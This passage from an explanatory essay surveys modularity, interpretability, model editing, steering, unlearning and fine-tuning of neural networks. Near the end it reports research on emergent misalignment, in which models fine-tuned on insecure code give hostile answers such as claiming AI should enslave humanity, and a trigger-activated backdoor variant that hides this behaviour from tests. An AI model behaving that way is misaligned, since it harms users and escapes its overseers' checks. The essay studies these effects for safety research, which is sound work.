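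Twelve groups with no connections between them would score 0. Small image classifiers with random weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight went to other groups.

Training usually lowered the score, but if training merely makes a few weights large and the rest small, some groups will look separate by chance. So Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the trained network had a lower score than its shuffled copies.

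The results were mixed. Small networks trained with dropout usually divided better than their shuffles. Two common penalties on large weights improved the raw scores of simple classifiers but made the comparison with the shuffles worse. VGG, a mid-sized network trained on a standard set of small photographs, mostly did no better than its shuffles unless the researchers had both used dropout and pruned it (deleted its weakest connections). Yet about six well-known classifiers, trained by others on the much larger ImageNet collection, all divided better than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. The wiring of trained networks evidently has some structure, but dividing better than a shuffled network is a weak test, and passing it does not mean that a network has separable parts.

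Clusterability also depends on the task. The researchers showed networks two digits side by side and trained them to give the last digit of the sum, so that each half needed its own processing. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks that saw the same digit class twice. In a smaller experiment, which used a network with three layers of 64 neurons and images of 7 by 7 pixels, penalising poor clusterability during training reduced accuracy only slightly.

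If groups like these matched functions, an engineer could find the group responsible for deception, set its weights to zero and retrain the network briefly to repair the damage. Injuries to particular brain regions impair particular abilities, which gives some reason to hope that networks have such groups too. But nearby neurons in a brain can communicate faster and with less energy than distant ones, which favours local groups. A standard network lacks this pressure, because each neuron in a layer can connect equally easily to every neuron in the next.

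A network's wiring may also be a poor guide to whether its parts are functionally separate. Two strong connections can cancel each other, so two groups of neurons can look closely linked when one has no influence on the other. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which groups neurons by similarity instead of by their connections, also cautions that modularity in graph theory differs from functional modularity in engineering.

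Salatiello's review is more optimistic, partly because it counts more things as modules. It includes the layers of a network and the "experts" in some large language models, which are alternative blocks that a learned router chooses between. Its formal definition requires only that the network's function can be rewritten as a combination of other functions, which is true of almost any network if single neurons count as modules. Its informal criteria are more demanding: modules typically specialise, exchange little information and work largely independently. The review also lists what engineers can do with modules, including splitting up a problem, substituting one module for another, leaving one out and moving one to a new system. Engineers can do little of this with a layer of a trained network, because the next layer depends on the exact form of its activations.

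### What recent models contain

Superposition suggests that the useful parts are directions rather than neurons. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this idea led to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can recognise what many of these features represent. But the combination doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the remaining error as poorly understood and perhaps irreducible.

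Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and tried to show how features combine to produce an answer. At Anthropic, they studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Between its attention layers, a transformer has blocks that process each position separately. The researchers trained millions of new units, with only about a hundred active at each position, to reproduce the output of those blocks, then replaced the blocks with these units. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had excluded those on which the original model was very confident.

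To study one prompt, they added back whatever the new units had missed, which restored the original output exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the same correction on GPT-2 Small, a much older model. The corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes with nothing leading into them, so the diagram doesn't show where they come from. The diagram also takes the attention patterns as given. For example, when the model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", the diagram showed how features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to the letters DAG after an N already in the prompt. "National" barely appeared, and the researchers suspect that it acted mainly through attention.

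Even so, the diagrams are far more informative than a list of neurons. When the researchers altered a feature, the effects mostly matched the diagram qualitatively. Pruning removed about nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by 20%, but the pruned diagram for a single prompt often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. An engineer who wants to replace a part needs to know its connections on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found those general connections harder to interpret, because interference introduces many that mean little, though they did work out how the model adds small numbers.

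Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) require the components to add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. If the sum is exact, no part of the weights is left over, which avoids one weakness of feature dictionaries. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known structure. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey demonstrated a version that needs less compute, also on toy networks.

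*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents striking evidence for a distinct part in a recent model. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers computed a direction in the model's activations for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. On average over 1,000 prompts, shifting the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later. Typically no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers call the combinations that the model can form from so few directions the J-space.

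In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, and a part outside it. Swapping only the part inside succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

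So a small part of the activations, the J-space, has a specialised job that the rest cannot do, but that doesn't make it a separate part. It never holds more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and most of the model's features lie outside it. Variance doesn't measure computation, so this does not mean that 90% of the work is unexplained. Many circuits read from the J-space and write to it, which makes it more like an interface between parts than a part itself. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the model has no obviously separable processors for its input, unlike the brain in the neuroscience theory they borrow.

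### Training networks to have parts

If ordinary training does not reward separation, developers can change it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task did not require.

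One task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one unit detected the opening mark and another registered whether it was single or double. An attention head used the first unit's output to locate the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the quotation. A programmer might have written a similar algorithm. Across the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

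Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models improved the trade-off between ability and clarity, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried pairing a sparse model with an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one, and they call the results preliminary. This use may be more practical, since few companies would accept a hundredfold increase in computation.

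Gradient routing separates only what the developer chooses. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Here the developer multiplies each update by a factor that depends on the example $x$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, m_w(x) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

If $m_w(x)$ is zero, the example $x$ does not change the weight $w$. A developer could let texts about virology update only one region of the network, then delete that region after training. Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a language model of about 700 million parameters, and with stories about forests in one of 28 million. Deleting the region made the models much worse at the chosen subject and somewhat worse on other subjects. The method also worked when they had labelled only some of the relevant text, apparently because the region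 learned from related text once it had begun to specialise.

Gradient routing adds much less computation than weight sparsity, but it also creates much less structure. The developer has to know before training which ability to isolate, and the region that holds it may be as tangled inside as any other network. In the terms of Salatiello's list, gradient routing lets people exclude a part but not substitute a better one. They also can't use it on a model that is already trained. For those models, they have to use methods such as knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change a stored fact. A more recent programme called intentional design aims to use knowledge of a network's internals to guide what the network learns.

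### The comparison with living things

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue that such repairs don't go deep enough. They compare machine learning with the twentieth-century view of evolution, which treated it as slow statistical change in a population and paid little attention to how organisms develop. Developmental biology added an account of the structures that let organisms change quickly while continuing to function. They argue that neural networks lack comparable structures, so people cannot decompose them or modify them at a low level, which makes AI "inherently uncontrollable and unreliable beyond its statistical guarantees".

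Erden and Faltings's best evidence comes from networks that learn one task after another. Training adjusts the weights to suit the average of the examples it gets. If the new examples contain nothing from the old task, nothing protects the weights that task relied on, and performance on it drops sharply. They call this destructive adaptation. They acknowledge that the same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, or if the developers mix in old examples, but object that storing old examples becomes impractical over a long working life. This objection is fair for a robot that must learn for years, but less so for a company that keeps its training data.

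Other steps in the argument are weaker. Calling the structure that networks learn "completely incomprehensible" was an exaggeration in 2025 and is more of one after the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gao's sparse models also came from ordinary gradient-based training with an added constraint, so such training doesn't rule out clear parts, even if they take more compute. A system whose parts aren't separate can still be controllable, because feedback can make up for their interactions, as it does in a thermostatic mixer. Organisms are also an imperfect model of separation, since a single gene often affects several traits.

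Erden and Faltings are more convincing when they list what engineers want to do with the parts of a system. One item is using learned representations in other software, which search programs already do. They routinely compare the activations that a network produces for a query with those it produced for each document. The list also includes validating the internal structure and building in a designer's own knowledge. Nobody can yet take the part of a frontier language model that does one job, check it against a specification and replace it with a better version.

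## Changing a network by editing its weights or activations

A developer who wants to correct one thing in a network does not have to replace a part. They can also change some of the weights directly, or alter the activations while the network runs. Most research on such edits concerns single facts, because it is easy to check whether a fact has changed. Take a language model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and suppose somebody wants it to answer "Paris". (Researchers often practise on false facts. A model may already be close to giving a true answer, which makes the edit look better than it is.)

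A good edit has to take effect, so that the model now answers "Paris" to that prompt (researchers call this efficacy). It should also extend to other wordings of the question and to whatever follows from the new fact, for example that visitors to the Space Needle need euros (generalisation). And it should leave the model's other knowledge unchanged, so that the model still places Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle (specificity, or locality).

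Specificity corresponds to the off-diagonal entries of Suh's design matrix, with edits as the settings and the model's answers as the functions. The match is imperfect because some of those entries should not be zero. An edit that changed only one sentence would be perfectly uncoupled but nearly useless. The designer of a tap has a short list of functions to keep separate, but nobody has a complete list of the answers that should change when a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris.

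Tests of an edit can only sample the facts it should leave unchanged, and the results depend heavily on which facts are sampled. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) compared several editing methods on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On zsRE, an older benchmark that checks each edit against one unrelated fact, all the methods and the unedited model scored between 23% and 25% for specificity. The paper also introduced CounterFact, which tests neighbours of the edited subject, such as other buildings in the same city. There, the methods' specificity ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%.

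### Finding a fact and overwriting it

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which became the template for many later methods. The researchers first look for where the network retrieves a fact. They run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and save all the activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the prompt's subject. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one layer and one word, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

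Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP blocks, which sit between the attention layers.

ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a memory. When the model reads "Space Needle", a vector $k_*$, the key, enters the matrix, and a value $Wk_*$ comes out. To estimate the key, ROME averages it over a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much about how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights:

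$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the block returns the new value. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row, though it can still alter every number in the matrix.

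The formula also shows what happens to other facts. For a different key $k$, the output shifts by the same correction, $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This is the formula for an off-diagonal entry. When $C$ is the identity matrix and the keys have length 1, the entry equals the overlap between the two keys. If the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, overlapped with the Space Needle's by 0.2, its output would shift towards Paris a fifth as much as the Space Needle's. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable. The real $C$ helps by making the change smaller in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

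ROME was tested on 7,500 CounterFact records, with each edit made to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Specificity fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as effective but reduced specificity to 40.4%. Volunteers also compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after a more constrained form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

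### A consequence that the edit misses

Suppose ROME edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, and the model gives the new answer however the question is worded. When asked for the iconic landmark in Seattle, the model may still name the Space Needle, even though this contradicts the edit. Meng and colleagues explain that the model stores the link from the landmark to the city separately from the link from the city to the landmark, so changing both takes two edits. The update acts on the key for "Space Needle", and a question about Seattle produces a different key.

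A database would answer both questions from the same entry. Changing the city in the Space Needle's row would change the answer to "Where is it?" and remove the Space Needle from the list of things in Seattle. The model has no such single entry, so an editor has to think of each consequence and edit it separately, or hope that one edit also changes the related answers.

An edit sometimes changes more than the intended fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These statements are consistent with the new fact, but they are false and were not part of the edit. A test that checks only whether the model gives the new fact when the prompt is reworded would count this text as a success.

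### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's search for the right layer looks like ordinary diagnosis. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this search makes edits work better. The study traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, through its layers and edited each fact at nine different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where the tracing found the fact.

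The tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make the result look slightly stronger than it is, because ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those experiments, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was still unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more.

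This weakens the analogy with repair. A mechanic replaces a leaking brake hose because replacing some other part would not stop the leak. In GPT-J, editing a part other than the one identified as responsible works about as well as editing the identified part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found the responsible part, although Meng and colleagues had used it as evidence for that.

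Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at other layers. If so, an edit works more by bypassing the old fact than by correcting it, and the old fact may still be in the weights. They did not test this explanation, and they studied only short factual sentences in two fairly small models. The tracing did show that the end of the subject's name is a good position for an edit, but it could not identify the best layer for a particular fact.

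### Realistic answers

By 2025, papers on editing commonly reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on questions that a model had got wrong before editing, and checked the answers the way one would check any chatbot's. Edited versions of Llama-2-7B-chat answered 38.5% of the questions correctly.

Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers ran their tests. Many used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct answer so far and predicts only the next token. A model that should say "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" gets "Wilhelm" even if its own first word was wrong. These researchers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B stop by itself, ROME's score on bare questions dropped from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right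 answer and then repeated it or added something false.

When the model says "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times, it has arguably learned the fact, but the repetition is an unwanted side effect of the edit that the earlier tests did not reveal. Scores on zsRE and CounterFact also fell sharply under the realistic procedure, to averages of 43.8% and 55.7%, so the new questions do not explain most of the drop.

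A company would also need to make many corrections to the same model. After 1,000 edits, one at a time, ROME got at most 0.1% of the edited questions right on any of three models. A restrained form of fine-tuning called FT-M did best, with an average of 40.5%, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, left unrelated answers intact and got only about 2% of the edits right. (The paper gives 9.3% as the average for all methods except FT-M. Its own table shows that this figure includes FT-M, and that the others averaged under 3%.)

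### Thousands of edits

Newer methods try to stop edits from accumulating damage. The most influential is AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed to leave a chosen set of facts completely untouched. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute a matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. They then allow only changes of the form $\Delta P$:

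$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Whatever $\Delta$ is, the outputs for those 100,000 keys stay the same.

For example, suppose the protected keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the new fact has the key $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The edit can change only the weights that multiply the third coordinate, because both protected keys are zero there. The new key's third coordinate is only 0.6, so the weights must change about 1.67 times as much as they would without the restriction. If $(0,0,1)$ were also protected, no edit would be permitted.

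Real networks are in this last situation. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the known keys typically extend in every direction, leaving no free space. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the keys extend very little as if they were empty. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs the protected facts, and these disturbances add up over successive edits.

At first, this hardly affects efficacy. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, and 94.2% when the prompts were reworded. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, scored about 65% on both. But AlphaEdit's specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which means that many neighbouring facts had also changed. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results and then made further edits.

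| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Efficacy here means that the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so a score near 50% is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the test. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

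AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 even at 2,000 edits, possibly because these models arrange or rescale their layers differently. More worryingly, the edited models often wrote incoherent text even when efficacy was near 99%. The researchers found a fault in the text-generation code, but fixing it did not solve the problem, so it is unclear how much of the incoherence came from the editing.

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, penalises disturbing the known facts and protects earlier edits. They made 10,000 edits one at a time, whereas Suresh and Hariharan had used batches of 100. Liu and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most likely output. BetaEdit scored 73.2% on Llama-3-8B, 78.5% on Qwen3-4B and 86.0% on GPT-J. AlphaEdit scored zero on the first two and 82.6% on GPT-J.

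Llama-3-8B also kept most of its general ability under BetaEdit, scoring 57.4% on MMLU after 10,000 edits compared with 60.1% after 300. Its specificity on CounterFact, under the stricter scoring, fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. A general-knowledge test can therefore miss most of the damage to facts neighbouring an edited one.

BetaEdit also depends on each edit being about a different subject. When Liu and colleagues attached the edits to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, success on Llama-3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and by 2,000 edits the model was ruined. They expect similar problems when several edits concern one subject, which is a common need, for example when correcting a politician's biography.

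Researchers also disagree about why AlphaEdit works as well as it does. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's matrix $P$ is almost the identity matrix, so it leaves most changes nearly as they were. Switching it off made little difference. Most of the model's protection came from a penalty on large changes to the weights. Making $P$ stricter improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because the directions it blocked also carried information needed for the new facts.

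Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the forbidden directions and makes changes to sensitive weights expensive. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change to one weight and $F_{ij}$ measures how strongly the model's error on a set of exam questions responds to that weight. This resembles adjusting a coupled tap with the help of its design matrix, except that $F$ is only a rough estimate and ignores interactions between weights. On Llama-3-8B, the gain over AlphaEdit was modest, with specificity of 75.7% against 73.3% and nearly equal efficacy.

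*FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which concerns merging edits from several contributors, mentions EvoEdit, a method that updates the protected directions as edits accumulate. Editing methods have improved since ROME, but the best results come mostly from short prompts about separate subjects, and few have been tested with the realistic checks that reduced 96% to 38.5%.

### Steering with activations

Steering leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer, the developer adds a vector to the activations $h$ each time the network runs:

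$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ represents a concept or manner, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A simple way to find $v$ is to record the activations for a set of polite texts and a set of rude ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have used a similar method to find directions for character traits, called persona vectors. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also has a direction that can be used as $v$. The developer can undo the change by no longer adding the vector, so steering doesn't accumulate damage as repeated weight edits do.

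Adding a direction has side effects while it is applied. In the earlier two-neuron network for cricket, cheese and Peru, a text about cheese gives a cheese reading of 1. Adding the cricket direction at strength 1 reduces that reading to 0.5, and adding it at strength 2 reduces it to 0. Features overlap in large models too, so a developer has to find a strength that produces the desired effect without spoiling the rest of the answer. The best strength may vary from prompt to prompt.

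Prompting and fine-tuning are easier ways than steering to get the behaviour a developer wants. *AxBench* (2025) compares these approaches on tasks in which a model must follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its response. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than even simple baselines, which disappointed people who had hoped that a dictionary of recognisable features could also be used to control a model.

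Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They used supervised examples to help choose and label the features, and the autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. So part of the earlier failure probably came from choosing the wrong features or mislabelling them. But autoencoders are supposed to find features without labelled examples, so needing them removes some of the method's appeal. Coming close to LoRA's result is also not yet a reason to prefer steering to LoRA.

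### Removing knowledge

Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus. This is called unlearning. A basic version trains the finished model to do badly on the unwanted material while still doing well on everything else:

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - \beta\,L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the model's error on ordinary text, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is its error on the unwanted text, and $\beta$ is the weight given to forgetting. The three tests are still whether the model fails on the unwanted questions, fails on reworded versions of them, and keeps its knowledge of harmless biology. But a model can pass all three and still contain the unwanted knowledge, because the objective depends only on its outputs.

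Retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to unlearn, then testing it on the rest, is a much better check of unlearning than testing it without retraining. Suppose a model can state 100 facts about a virus. Unlearning might erase those facts, or it might only train the model to answer vaguely whenever the virus comes up. The model would fail the same questions in both cases, but briefly retraining it on five of the facts can help tell them apart. If the facts were erased, the model learns those five and perhaps whatever follows from them. If it was only trained to be vague, five clear answers may be enough to undo that training, and the other 95 facts come back.

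Experiments by Hase and colleagues give some reason to expect that an edit can remove a fact from a model's answers while leaving it in the weights, because the edit may work by overriding the stored information. Tracing was also little help in choosing the layer at which to erase a fact, so a developer can't simply use it to locate the fact and delete it. The risk that someone will recover the fact is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

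The alternative is to never teach the model the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. This fits the virus example, since brief retraining cannot bring back 95 facts that the model never learned. But someone with the missing texts and enough computing power can still train the model on them, and filtering doesn't stop a capable model from using a document that a user pastes into the prompt.

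Filtering has its own specificity problem. A paper on vaccines may contain much of the same information as a paper on weapons, so a broad filter removes useful biology, while a narrow one leaves in texts from which the model can piece together what was removed. The developer also has to know what to exclude before training starts, so filtering can't help with a model that is already in use. Training a large model again can take months, which makes filtering impractical for correcting a single fact, such as the location of a building.

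## Changing a network by further training

Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means running the ordinary training cycle a little longer on new examples, rather than by editing individual weights or starting again with filtered data. Suppose a chatbot agrees with whatever its users believe. Its developer can collect a thousand conversations in which an assistant politely sticks to the facts and train the model to predict those replies, without needing to know which weights produce the flattery.

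If good replies are hard to write but easy to recognise, the developer can score the model's own replies instead. In a simple version of this method, called reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply $y$, a person or a program gives it a reward $r$, and every weight changes by a small amount:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial w}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model assigned to its reply, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Replies that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

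ROME needs a subject, a layer and an estimated key for every fact it changes. Fine-tuning needs only examples or rewards, so it also works for traits that nobody can locate in a network, such as tone or honesty. But the developer specifies only what the model should do on the chosen examples, and the update can alter every weight and therefore any other behaviour.

### The case that networks are easy to shape

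In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that this gives developers far more power over AI than anyone has over people. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. A developer can read every weight in a network and calculate how to change each one to get a desired behaviour. Belrose and Pope therefore call AI systems "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". They add that a developer can run an experiment on a model, reset it and try again, which no psychologist can do with a person. In their view, training would even tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, by taking apart the circuitry behind the plan and reusing it to improve performance.

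Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts the facts about access. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and adjust them all. But if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, Byrnes thinks it might take decades to give a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana". If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain that quite soon. (Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, expected good tools for such questions in less than ten years.)

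The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on in them. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point of the argument, which was that an optimiser with access to the weights controls a system better than one without it, even if the person using it does not know how the system works inside.

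Pope is right that fine-tuning a network does not require understanding it, but that does not show how specific the changes are. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, another safety researcher, agreed with much of the list of advantages but worried that human raters reward whatever looks good to them, which may not be what they want.

Byrnes also doubts that the argument covers systems that keep learning while in use, as people do, because every experiment would change the system slightly. Belrose replied that developers could let such a system learn during the experiments and see what happens.

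### What a training step does to other answers

Access to the weights does let a developer calculate side effects, one prompt at a time. Let $L_a$ be the model's error on a training example and $L_b$ its error on some other prompt, measured against a particular answer. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the rates at which an error changes with each weight. One small training step on the first example changes the second error by about

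$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b$$

As with ROME, the side effect depends on overlap, in this case between the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the step doesn't change the model's response to the second prompt. If they point in similar directions, the step also makes the second answer more likely.

Neuroscientists cannot do a comparable calculation for a brain. But the developer has to think of the second prompt before using the formula, and somebody who fine-tunes a model to write a certain kind of code has no obvious reason to check how the update affects its opinions about humanity. The formula also covers only one small step, while fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

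### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in 2025, which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The training had its intended effect. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time.

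The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile to people, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did, according to Nature Asia, a news site of the journal's publisher. Asked for its philosophical views, the model might answer that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia reports that it also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20% overstates how often an ordinary user would see such answers, because the researchers had picked those questions. On a broader set they had chosen in advance, the share was about 6%.

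Fine-tuning a comparison model on secure code did not produce hostile answers, so neither further training in general nor training on code explains the effect. In another dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Training on this dataset produced almost no hostile answers. Because the replies were the same in both insecure-code datasets, a developer who inspected only the replies could not have told which dataset would produce hostile answers.

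In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

These results count against narrow modification because the researchers set out to change one behaviour and unintentionally changed many others. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an Intelligibberish blog post about the research, reports that safety experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result. The secure-code comparison limits the conclusion, though. Plenty of fine-tuning causes no such side effects, but it is difficult to know in advance which kind will.

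### Why the change spreads

A made-up model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its tendency to give harmful answers be

$$z = g + n c$$

where $c$ is 1 for prompts about code and 0 for all others. The weight $g$ affects every subject, and $n$ affects only code. If all the training examples are about code, the error depends only on the sum $g + n$, and it changes at the same rate with either weight. Starting from zero, the two weights therefore grow together. To raise the harmful tendency on code by 4, training raises each weight by 2, and the tendency on every other subject rises by 2 as well. If the developer adds enough harmless examples on other subjects, they hold $g$ near zero, and $n$ has to rise to 4.

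In real models, the general change may have an advantage over the narrow one. Intelligibberish describes experiments in which separate fine-tuning runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution also had a lower training error than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbances. The post is a second-hand account, but other work also suggests this advantage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well, though such runs may exist under other schedules.

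Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if much of the change worked like $g$. The original model's activations on a question helped to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. A developer can therefore foresee some of the unevenness, at least for questions they have thought to test.

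The damage is surprisingly easy to undo. Researchers at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, the misaligned answers had disappeared from their tests. This supports Belrose and Pope, since the repair took little data and required no knowledge of the network's parts. But developers can only repair damage they notice, and they would probably miss it in the version with a trigger. Easy fine-tuning also helps anyone who wants to undo a developer's improvements.

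### Ten fixes found by trial and error

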